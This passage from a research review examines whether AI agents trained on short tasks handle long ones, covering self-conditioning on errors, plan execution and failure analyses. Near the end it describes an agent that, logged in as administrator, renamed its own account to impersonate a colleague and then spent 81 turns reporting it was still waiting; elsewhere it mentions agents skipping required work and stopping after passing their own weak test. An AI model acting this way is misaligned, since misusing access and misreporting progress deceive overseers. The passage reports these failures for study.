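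It may be possible to train a summariser from records of long runs, without any long training episodes. *SUMONE* (2026) hides parts of an agent's history and has a second model fill them in from the summary and the remaining context. The summariser earns a reward for accurate reconstruction, minus a penalty for length. However, a summary can be good for reconstructing the past and still omit what the agent needs next, which is why Li, Hou and colleagues scored only the finished task.

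## Do skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones?

A skill can carry over to tasks of a different length or to a different subject. An agent that has learned to process a table in four steps may be able to do the same kind of work over sixteen steps. An agent that has learned to keep improving a program for hours may also keep improving its answer to a research question. The claim about episode length concerns carryover to longer tasks. An experiment that tests this claim has to make tasks longer without changing the individual steps. Otherwise, failure on the longer tasks may only mean that their steps were harder.

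### From four steps to sixteen

Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, came close to this with simple table-processing jobs. Each step sorts or filters the rows of a table, selects columns or transforms numbers, and software does the calculation. The agent sees all the tables produced so far and two possible next operations, and it has to pick the right one and write the command for it. It may make up to twice as many calls as the job needs. A wrong call counts toward that limit but does no other damage.

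The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate correct actions, with separate versions for jobs of 4, 8 and 16 steps. The table shows how many of 20 test jobs each version completed.

| Training | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-step jobs | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Jobs of the tested length | 20 | 20 | 17 |

Each version trained on 800 actions, so the 16-step version trained on 50 complete jobs and the 4-step version on 200. But the longer jobs gave the model more text to process, so the amount of training was not really equal.

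Compounding errors do not explain the failure. The researchers also placed the 4-step version in correct intermediate states and asked only for the next action, so earlier mistakes could not affect the result. From the fifth step onwards, it was right 69% of the time in 8-step jobs and 50% of the time in 16-step jobs. With two operations to choose from, 50% is about what guessing would achieve.

The difference was the prompt, which grows with each step. By the end of a 16-step job, it contains the results of 15 earlier steps, while in a 4-step job it never contains more than three. When the researchers hid the contents of every table except the one needed next, the same model completed all 20 of the 8-step jobs and 18 of the 16-step ones. It had learned the actions but could not apply them when the prompt contained so many tables.

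Hiding the other tables also gives the agent a hint about which one matters. To separate the two effects, Nie and colleagues left every table visible and named the one needed next. The model then completed 7 of 20 jobs, compared with none without the hint and 19 with both the hint and the reduced view. In another test, a longer prompt alone did little harm. Adding eight irrelevant tables lengthened the average prompt from 542 to 2,390 tokens, and success on 8-step jobs fell from 8 of 20 to 7. They conclude that the visible contents matter, but they cannot say whether the cause is the amount of content, its position, its prominence or the length of the prompt.

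Training on full-length jobs had a similar weakness. Three versions that trained on 16-step jobs with the reduced view completed all 50 test jobs in that view and none when every table was visible. Those that trained with every table visible completed between 35 and 49 of the jobs when tested the same way. So matching what the agent sees in training to what it sees in use mattered at least as much as the number of steps, and moving to longer jobs can break that match.

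The experiment leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. The training examples supplied the right action at every step, so the agent never had to explore or work out which decision had caused a failure, and wrong calls did no damage that needed repair. The test of whether skills carried over from 4 to 16 steps also used only the smallest model. Without any training on 16-step jobs, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 16 of 20 when every table was visible. It made at least one rejected call in every run and recovered.

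Nie and colleagues also trained the 27-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, the simulator of school experiments. After training only on tasks with solutions of up to 24 actions, it completed 26 of 30 runs on new short tasks but only 5 of 30 on tasks with solutions of 41 to 100 actions. This looks like the same failure in a larger model, but training on a mix of lengths did not fix it. Across short, medium and long tasks, the model trained on the mix completed 27 of 90 runs, while the one trained on short tasks completed 46. The mixed version did so despite choosing the reference action more often (82% against 70%). The long tasks also come from different kinds of experiment, so the researchers do not treat the result as an effect of length.

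### How many long examples does an agent need?

Ordinary language models were trained on so much text that nobody knows which long tasks they have already seen. Men, Jin and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation avoided this problem in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) by training a model from scratch on synthetic tasks alone. The model had to make a target item by combining ingredients into intermediate products and then combining those. In one of the three invented worlds, for example, Crystalgrain and Glowfern make a Quartz Solution. The prompt lists the available ingredients, including some useless ones, but not the recipes, which the model must have learned in training.

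Short tasks needed one to five combinations, middle tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more. The short training data included parts of longer tasks but no complete ones. The table shows the share of new tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Training data | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 93.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| All short, 5% of middle | 93.8% | 51.9% | 1.3% |
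| All short and middle, 5% of long | 91.3% | 47.3% | 11.5% |
| All short and middle, 50% of long | 98.5% | 90.0% | 78.5% |

The percentages in the left-hand column are shares of the data available at each length, so "5% of middle" means 5% of the available middle-length data, not 5% of all the training data.

The first row shows a much sharper drop than compounding errors would produce. The model trained only on short tasks solved 90% of them in single attempts. If those tasks took three steps on average, its reliability per step was about 96.5%, and the formula pⁿ from earlier would predict success on roughly 78% of seven-step tasks. The model solved only 0.4% of middle tasks, so it was missing something that longer tasks require, such as keeping track of a deeper tree of intermediate products.

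Training on 5% of the middle-length examples raised success on middle tasks from 0.8% to 51.9%, but long tasks required a larger share of examples. The same 5% share of long examples raised success on long tasks to only 11.5%, and reaching 78.5% took half of the long data. Skill at one length also barely carried over to the next. A model trained on all the short and middle data succeeded in 88% of its attempts at middle tasks but less than 2% of its attempts at long ones.

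The exact figures may vary a good deal between training runs. Adding 5% of the long data to all the short and middle data cut success per attempt on middle tasks from 88% to 42%, and it is hard to see how a few extra examples could cause that drop. Raising the share of middle data from 5% to 50% hardly changed the result on middle tasks, but using all of it nearly doubled success per attempt.

The form of the examples mattered as well as their length. A model that learned to first work out in writing which intermediate products it needed and then act beat one that learned only the actions by 9 percentage points on short tasks and 46 on long ones. Poor examples also did more harm on longer tasks. When clumsy solutions outnumbered good ones two to one, the model could still do some short tasks but almost no long ones.

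This is the strongest evidence that short tasks alone can fail to teach longer ones. But a model trained from scratch on short tasks has never processed a project history, a long proof, or any other sequence as long as those in the test. A pretrained model has already processed such sequences before it starts training on short tasks.

### Making a task shorter without cutting it off

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that skills carried over between task lengths much better with RL. Their study, *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, used tasks that differed only in how many actions they required, with the same rules and the same reasoning at every step. Greater length alone made training unstable, because of the exploration and credit assignment problems described earlier.

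The researchers then reduced the number of steps in two ways. They let the agent use macro actions, each of which bundles several ordinary actions. In Sudoku, a macro action might fill in five cells at once. They also broke the goal into subgoals. Both methods made training more stable and improved performance on Sudoku, on the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and on web navigation. Agents trained with fewer steps also did better on longer versions of the tasks, without further training. Kim and colleagues call this "horizon generalization".

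Fewer steps can help so much because the chance of completing a task falls with each decision it requires. If an untrained agent makes each decision correctly 80% of the time, it completes a 20-action task in about 1% of attempts, too few for GRPO to learn much. If macro actions reduce the task to four decisions, and the agent makes them with the same accuracy, it succeeds 41% of the time.

A task shortened like this is still complete, so the agent sees how the puzzle ends and earns its reward for finishing it, unlike the web agents whose five-step limit cut tasks off. The study therefore supports training on short, complete tasks, but provides no evidence for cutting long ones off.

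Its tasks also favour carry-over, because the researchers designed every step to follow the same rules. A longer puzzle requires more of the same decisions, much as the hopping robot only had to keep hopping. Men and colleagues' longer tasks had deeper trees of products to work through, and Nie and colleagues' had more tables to ignore.

According to labindex's *horizon length*, a summary of the study, agents eventually collapsed when the number of steps grew again during training. This seems to conflict with earlier evidence, in which Shen and colleagues' web agents improved under a rising limit and Motwani and colleagues' mathematics model improved as it trained on longer and longer chains. The size of the increase may explain the difference, since an agent learns little at a length where it almost never succeeds.

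### Learning a long task in pieces

Another way to shorten training is to keep the long task but train on parts of it. *KLong* applies this to reproducing the results of machine-learning papers, which can take an agent 12 hours. The researchers recorded thousands of runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These recordings were too long for the context window of the model they wanted to train, so they cut each one into overlapping pieces. Every piece begins with the task instructions and the agent's reading of the paper, then skips to a later stretch of the work.

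The training lengthened the agent's average run on PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 such papers, from 115 turns to 733 and raised its average score from 38.6 to 55.9. RL with rising time limits added another 6.7 points. The final score of 62.6 was still below the 69.8 of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the model the agent had imitated.

So an agent can learn to work through a task longer than anything it processes at once in training. But the pieces it trains on come from every stage of a long task. A piece from hour ten includes a half-finished project with its accumulated results and errors, which a collection of short tasks would never contain. KLong overcomes a memory limit in training, but someone still has to produce the long runs.

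The rise from 38.6 to 55.9 reflects more than the effect of length. The earlier version of the model had trained on general knowledge, coding, mathematics and search, and the recordings also gave it its first extensive practice at reproducing papers. The scaffold also helped make the runs long, because during the early part of each run it disabled the command for ending the task.

The improvement extended to benchmarks of bug fixing, command-line work, code security and machine-learning competitions, none of which the new training was designed for. Skills therefore carried over across subject matter, though all of these benchmarks involve technical work on a computer.

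### Long examples from other kinds of work

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* that short recordings can teach an agent commands, but not how to gather evidence, revise a strategy and build on intermediate results. They generated 1,535 command-line tasks from professional work in 25 fields, such as astronomy and chip design. One agent attempted each new task, and another checked whether the first had been able to skip work the task was meant to require. For example, if the environment already contained a function the agent was supposed to write, the software rebuilt the task without that function. Further rounds added requirements that depended on earlier results.

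DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted every task twice, and the researchers kept 2,852 recordings of its attempts. These recordings averaged 53 turns, while the same model's attempts at tasks in each of nine other collections averaged between 4 and 16. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 41.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 before it was trained to imitate the long recordings and 55.8% afterward.

A model trained from the same starting point on 327,200 recordings from one of the other collections, whose tasks averaged about 11 turns, scored 49.4%. Shorter recordings therefore helped too, but the long ones helped more, even though there were less than one-hundredth as many. Length may not be the reason, because the two collections also differ in their subjects and in how carefully their makers checked the tasks. Zou and colleagues did not train a model on shortened versions of their own recordings, which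 would have been a more direct test. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* reports such a test, a comparison of cut-offs in which longer recordings helped only up to a point.

The training also improved results on tasks it had not included. Success rose from 5.5% to 17.2% on AutomationBench, which tests office automation, and from 20.5% to 31.8% on VitaBench, a set of service tasks. Scores on single-turn mathematics also rose, but by only two problems out of 30 on AIME 2025. Gains on single-turn problems cannot come from getting better at long tasks, so some of the improvement on other tasks may also come from more general effects of imitating a stronger model.

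In one example, the model was more persistent after training. The researchers gave both the original and trained models 12 hours to combine images from several viewpoints into a three-dimensional scene. The original model stopped after 12 minutes because it had scored well on a test it had designed. That test compared the result with only one viewpoint, so it missed surfaces visible only from the others. The trained model kept experimenting. It left out one viewpoint at a time, found the gaps and revised its method, and its final score on a hidden test was 27% higher. This is a selected example, so it doesn't show how often the trained model succeeds, but 12 hours is far longer than a typical recording in its training.

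*AREX-2* (2026), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, tests more deliberately whether skills carry over between subjects. Its developers hypothesize that noticing where a solution falls short, deciding what to change and continuing after a failed attempt are the same skills in any field. So they collected long recordings in machine learning and competitive programming, where a program can score every revision, and tested the resulting agent on web research, where it gets no score until the end.

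They describe the total improvement from repeated revision as roughly

r̄ × T*

where T* is the number of rounds that still bring a worthwhile gain, and r̄ is the average gain in those rounds. An agent that revises well but soon stalls has a high r̄ and a low T*. An agent that keeps going without learning anything has low values of both, however long it runs.

The recordings lasted hours and contained hundreds of tool calls, including failed experiments. The developers left the failures in the model's context but trained it only on the subsequent decisions that made progress. This gives the model practice at recovering from mistakes without teaching it to imitate them, which matters because clumsy examples did damage in Men and colleagues' experiment.

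On competitive programming, the 27-billion-parameter AREX-2 was still improving in the fifth hour. Its average score was 54.4 after one hour, 65.9 after two and 70.7 after five, while the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped at 44.7 after two hours. In web research, AREX-2 answered 65% of BrowseComp questions correctly when it averaged 47 turns and 84% when it averaged 143. An earlier 122-billion-parameter agent from *AREX* (2026) scored more than 12 points lower at about 140 turns. Both agents trained on the same web-research data, but only AREX-2 also trained on the long recordings.

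The developers read this gap as evidence that skills carry over. But the two agents also started from different models, and nobody trained AREX-2's starting model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the old data alone. A better starting model could explain some or all of the difference.

Machine learning, one of the training subjects, allows a proper comparison between the trained model and the starting model, Qwen3.8-27B. The starting model won medals in 28.8% of competitions without help, and in 68.2% with written guidance and more rounds. After training, the model won medals in 81.8% with the same guidance and number of rounds. Most of the improvement therefore came from the guidance and extra rounds rather than from training on long recordings.

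### Several tasks in a row

An agent can also work through a series of short tasks without a reset between them, so that each task starts from the state the last one left. *CRONOS* (2026) tests this with robot arms controlled by OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, two models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Some versions of the models trained by RL in ordinary episodes of 80 steps, and others in 320-step runs that continued from one task to the next. All of them then attempted four tasks in a row.

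The two kinds of training gave similar results on the first task. On the second, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time after training in longer runs and 26% after training in ordinary episodes. For SpatialVLA, the rates were 33% and 18%. On the fourth task, training in longer runs nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and tripled SpatialVLA's, compared with ordinary episodes. The pattern was similar for sequences of tasks that did not appear in training.

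The first task went equally well, so the shorter episodes had taught the basic movements. They had not taught how to start a task with the arm and objects wherever the previous task had left them. Short episodes that start from those positions might teach this too, just as starting episodes in error states taught one robot to repair its mistakes.

Language-model agents seem to have the same difficulty. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, reports on *No Reset*, a paper by Romain Froger and colleagues. They turned two benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which conversation history, files and earlier errors carry forward. Agents that did well on separate tasks became less reliable on these sequences. RL on whole sequences made them more reliable, and the benefit extended to other kinds of task without further training. Voss gives no figures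 for the size of these effects.

Notes and files from earlier tasks can also help an agent when the tasks are related, although material from unrelated tasks is mostly something to ignore. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gave five agents series of three to five related research tasks, usually with 30 minutes for each. Agents that kept their notes and files found good solutions sooner than agents that started afresh, although the agents that started afresh often caught up near the deadline. In the synthetic series, the advantage was larger on every later task than on the first for all models except Sonnet 4.6. The paper used existing models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with no special training for the series.

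### Why the results disagree

Model size explains part of the disagreement. The clearest failures involve a model with 1.7 billion parameters and one trained from scratch, while the agents with good results on very long work have at least 27 billion parameters and extensive pretraining. Without further training, the 27-billion-parameter model completed most of the 16-step jobs on which the small one scored zero. But size cannot explain all of it, because the skill did carry over in Kim and colleagues' study, where the main model size was also 1.7 billion parameters, according to labindex.

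That study used RL, whereas Nie and colleagues used imitation, and their 4-step examples contained no crowded prompts to learn from. RL exposes an agent to the varied situations that its own choices produce, even in short episodes. But RL does not guarantee carry-over. Motwani and colleagues used it to train a model on single problems, and the model improved very little on chains of problems. Men and colleagues found that RL after pretraining helped only within a certain range of task lengths and data quality.

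The type of task matters at least as much. Researchers can lengthen a synthetic task without changing anything else, but the model has to learn its invented recipes from the training data alone. In real tasks, an agent can draw on what it already knows about software or research, so skills carry over more easily. But the results are harder to interpret, because a longer real task usually differs from a short one in subject and difficulty. ScienceWorld has this problem on a small scale, because its long tasks are different experiments from its short ones.

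"Longer" also meant different things in these studies. Kim and colleagues added more decisions of a familiar kind, and the skill carried over. Skills carried over poorly or not at all when extra length meant more tables in view, deeper chains of products or a scene left in disorder. In two of those cases, researchers restored much of the performance without training on longer tasks, or by training on only a few. Hiding the irrelevant tables was enough for the small model, and training on 5% of the middle-length examples let Men and colleagues' model solve more than half of the middle-length tasks. Nobody has yet run a similar test on a large pretrained model, comparing RL training on short pieces of real projects with RL training of the same model on whole projects.

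## Do agents still fail long tasks when they are given the plan?

If an agent still fails a long task when researchers give it the correct plan, poor planning cannot be the only cause. The agent might also be bad at planning, which this test does not measure because the agent is given the plan.

### A running sum with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires almost no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the result. If "alarm" is paired with 88 and "coach" with −31, the total after those two words is 57.

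The tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of them, got through 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the share of error-free runs would not have fallen below half until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so a fixed error rate compounding over many turns does not fully explain the failures.

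Larger models lasted longer, even though extra knowledge couldn't help with the task. The models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a number or add two numbers. Keeping a running total of numbers they received directly was harder, and combining this with the look-up was harder still. The main difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of a changing state while doing something else.

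### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer or because it contains the model's own errors. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so errors carried over from earlier turns did not count against it.

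Even with no errors in the history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which is the evidence for self-conditioning. Larger models lost less accuracy over long histories, but they were no less affected by errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but they too got worse as the researchers added errors. This is probably because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same way, so a transcript full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

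Removing old turns from the context helped, but this works because the models need only the latest total to continue a running sum. Asking the models to recheck their work helped much less. Gemma3 models improved at first but then filled their context windows with the extra text, and Qwen3 reasoning models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Other experiments found similar effects in small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that five models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters were more likely to repeat a failed tool call when their context included a record of it. Most of the effect came from including the call at all, and marking it as a failure increased the effect slightly. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small code-writing models did 6.1 percentage points worse after seeing their own failed program than when they started afresh. Seeing a similar amount of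 code from other, solved tasks did no harm. The effect faded at 7 billion parameters.

But experiments that insert errors may overstate the problem. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) found that when the model was likely to make a failed move anyway, the record of that failure made it less likely to repeat the move, though it often still did. The record mainly increased the model's chance of making moves it would not otherwise have made. The wrong answers that Sinha and colleagues inserted may therefore have done more harm than the models' own mistakes would.

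Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from realistic agent tasks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are subjective, and they include cases in which earlier errors led the agent to make an illogical plan. Poor execution can therefore cause poor planning, which makes the two harder to separate in real runs.

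### Why do reasoning models resist their own errors?

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. This is evidence against the claim that such skills require long training episodes, because much of the RL that produced reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, used single-turn questions.

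Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. RL may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever pattern is in its context, because it rewards correct answers. Or the models may resist errors because the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, which lets them start each turn fresh. The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Gemma3 models prompted to write out their steps still self-conditioned when their history contained flawed steps, so writing out the steps was not enough by itself.

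If the second explanation is right, the resistance may not extend to much real work. A model can ignore its old answers and work out the sum again because all the words and their numbers stay in the context, but a coding agent can't ignore a file it damaged at turn 5.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training more directly. They placed a wrong answer in the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's earlier reply, and then asked the same question again. These wrong answers reduced the performance of strong models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. This is a harder test of resistance than the running sum, because the context already contains a wrong answer to the same question.

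Nam and colleagues also trained open models by RL, and ordinary RL on single questions did not remove the weakness. When they put synthetic errors in the context during training, the models did 43% to 60% better after bad contexts than models trained by ordinary RL. This training did not need long episodes because the errors were in the context from the start. The result matches the earlier robot experiment, in which ordinary RL did not teach recovery but episodes that began after a mistake did. However, the models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and RL on a larger scale might achieve more without inserted errors.

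### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Sinha and colleagues were responding to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so adding disks makes the puzzle much longer without changing its rules. The others were Checker Jumping, where two rows of checkers swap places; Blocks World, where the player restacks blocks; and River Crossing, where pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together.

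As the puzzles grew, the models' accuracy fell and then collapsed to almost zero. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, but the models still failed at about the same size. They took this as evidence of a limit on reasoning, including the ability to follow logical steps. Sinha and colleagues instead took it as evidence that the models knew what to do but made mistakes in doing it.

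Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the failures to the experiment's design. Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. Long Tower of Hanoi solutions could also exceed the models' output limits. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. But Lawsen ran only a few trials, and a model could write this well-known program from memory. Lawsen estimated that an output limit of 64,000 tokens allows solutions for up to 12 or 13 disks, but most models failed before reaching nine. Lawsen suggested that they stopped early to avoid a very long answer.

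Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the longest ones from their revised paper, and noted that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. These early failures are good evidence against output limits as the main cause, but they are consistent with execution errors. If half of all runs have gone wrong by move 40 and the error rate is constant, only about 1% will reach move 255 without an error, so accuracy can collapse without any sudden loss of ability.

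A constant error rate does not fit all the results, though. It would predict about 58% success with five disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at that size, so the models must have become less reliable per move as the puzzle grew. The River Crossing results are even harder to explain by execution errors alone. The version with three pairs takes only 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong after about four. The difficulty was probably finding a valid sequence. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

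### Newer models with the strategy supplied

In Sinha and colleagues' 2025 results for leading models that could reason first, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 additions in a single turn at 80% accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Later models have been given different tests, but some still fail even when the prompt includes a full strategy.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave GPT-5.2, o4-mini and two other reasoning models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and allowed no outside tools. In Checker Jumping, most steps almost never went wrong, but a few went wrong more than half the time. The cause was often a copying mistake. After choosing the right move, o4-mini would leave out one checker from a long row of identical ones when it wrote down the new board. GPT-5.2 sometimes added one.

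Software can prevent many such errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh model call that saw only what it needed for that step, and asked repeatedly until one answer led by k votes. If each answer is independently right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

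pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing every move without an error. Requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. The model did not have to plan far ahead, because the researchers had already divided the task into steps.

Voting fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. GPT-5.2 never completed Checker Jumping with 15 checkers of each colour when it voted on each move separately. Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, also has the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current and the previous position, and uses those predictions to settle disagreements. LEAD succeeded in every run. Handling each move separately stops errors from spreading through the context, but the model then lacks information that could help it notice and correct them.

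*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on carrying out written arithmetic procedures. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Kimi-K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, lost more than 55 percentage points. The models did worse when a step could use results from up to seven steps back, and they almost never corrected a wrong first answer. But some of the failures may reflect difficult arithmetic, since repeated multiplication can produce very large numbers and the models had no calculator. The average also includes weak models that did badly even on short procedures.

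### Tests in which planning is the hard part

Planning benchmarks test the opposite case, where the model writes a plan but does not have to carry it out in a changing environment. A program checks whether the plan would work. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) separates planning from execution because a failed connection or faulty tool can otherwise make a good planner look bad.

PlanBench gives a model a starting state, a goal and the permitted actions for puzzles such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. Earlier models did badly, but *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% on four sets of these tasks without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but with a planning system built around it, it solved every task in three of the four sets. PlanBench is also fairly easy by current standards. Its block-stacking tasks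 use at most five blocks, and their shortest solutions have no more than 16 steps.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new and much harder tasks, some requiring more than 1,000 steps. They compared language models with conventional planning programs, including Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 International Planning Competition. They also replaced all meaningful names with random strings to test whether the models relied on familiar words.

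| Solver | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

These results contradict the general claim that language models cannot plan. They also show strong execution, because a model must track the effects of each action to write a valid plan of several hundred steps. But performance varied by type of task, and in Rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 tasks, while a standard planning program called LAMA solved 34. A failure on a very long plan is hard to interpret, since the model may have had a sound approach but lost track of the state while writing out the plan.

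The TravelPlanner benchmark is closer to ordinary office work. An agent searches travel databases and writes an itinerary that must meet both the user's explicit requirements, such as a budget, and commonsense ones. In the original result, cited in *TREK* (2026), GPT-4-Turbo produced a fully acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time. *TriFlow* (2025) reached 91.1% on the 180 validation tasks with a team of GPT-4o-based agents that could revise a plan up to eight times. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), a revision step that covered all the requirements raised success from 20% to 45%.

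An agent can score low on TravelPlanner even when it handles most requirements well. Before revision, the plans in one of that paper's tests met 89% of the individual commonsense requirements, but only 35% of the plans met all of them. TriFlow lists eight types of commonsense requirement, and a plan with an independent 89% chance of meeting each one would meet all eight 39% of the time. Much of the improvement since GPT-4-Turbo comes from software that checks and revises plans, so the scores do not show how well a current frontier model would do alone.

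### How much does a running sum resemble agent work?

The running sum shows that a model can fail a long task without making any planning error. But the task leaves out most of what makes real plans difficult, since every step has the same form, nothing unexpected happens, and only one sequence is correct. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

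Real agents often do not follow even their own plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had each of three models write a plan, then gave the plan to an ordinary agent loop using the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, only 12% to 25% of runs completed the planned steps in order. On WebArena, 42% to 68% did, but the rate fell sharply for long plans. With Qwen3.6, it was 59% for plans of four or five steps and 5% for plans of more than ten.

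The researchers then ran the agents with software that enforces a particular type of plan, such as working through a set of subgoals. Success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that failure to carry out plans was a large part of the problem, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. The best method on ALFWorld carried out several plans and chose the best result, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts. Leaving a plan can also be the right decision if the plan is wrong. The models were also poor at choosing which type of plan to use, which is a planning weakness.

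An agent may also have to change its plan because of what it finds. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, studied tasks with hidden preconditions, such as having to log in before making a payment. Their software keeps a stack of current goals and checks whether the active goal still helps with the overall task and whether the agent can achieve it now. If either check fails, the agent can add a missing step or return to an earlier goal. They conclude that agents benefit from revising the plan as well as the next action. But Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may base its new plan on a faulty observation.

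*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that agents acting in an environment often commit to one action at a time before they have a complete plan. Acting should make planning easier, since an agent can always write a full plan first and then carry it out. The agents also rarely check their beliefs about the current state and almost never recognise that a task is impossible. Supplying a valid plan would hide these weaknesses.

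Failures in other long tasks are more like those in the running sum. In *KellyBench* (2026), where models bet on matches over a simulated season, one model said it would retry with the correct command, then kept sending the same broken one. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, attributes failures to the growing amount of work to carry out and to errors in keeping track of state. But neither benchmark supplied a correct plan, so their results can't show how often agents would still fail if given one.

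A test that gives an agent the plan for a software project would be hard to run fairly. If the plan stayed fixed, the first unexpected bug could make it useless, so a later failure would not show that the agent was bad at execution. If an expert revised the plan after each surprise, the expert would be helping the agent recover.

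## What do the records of failed runs say went wrong?

It is hard to supply the plan fairly in a real project, so researchers also read the records of failed runs and label what went wrong. This method covers realistic work that the running sum leaves out, but one run often fits several labels.

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to message a colleague, Alex Turner, on the company chat to ask where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged in as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

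The agent made a planning error when it renamed an account instead of searching the staff directory, and an execution error when it messaged the wrong person. It also failed to recover, because it never checked whether the message had reached Turner, and it over-persisted by waiting for 81 turns. Which of these is counted in the statistics depends on the labelling rules.

### How often do agents plan badly?

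*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes an early count of what went wrong in failed runs. The paper comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, and the count covers 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an early reasoning model.

| What went wrong | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
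| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

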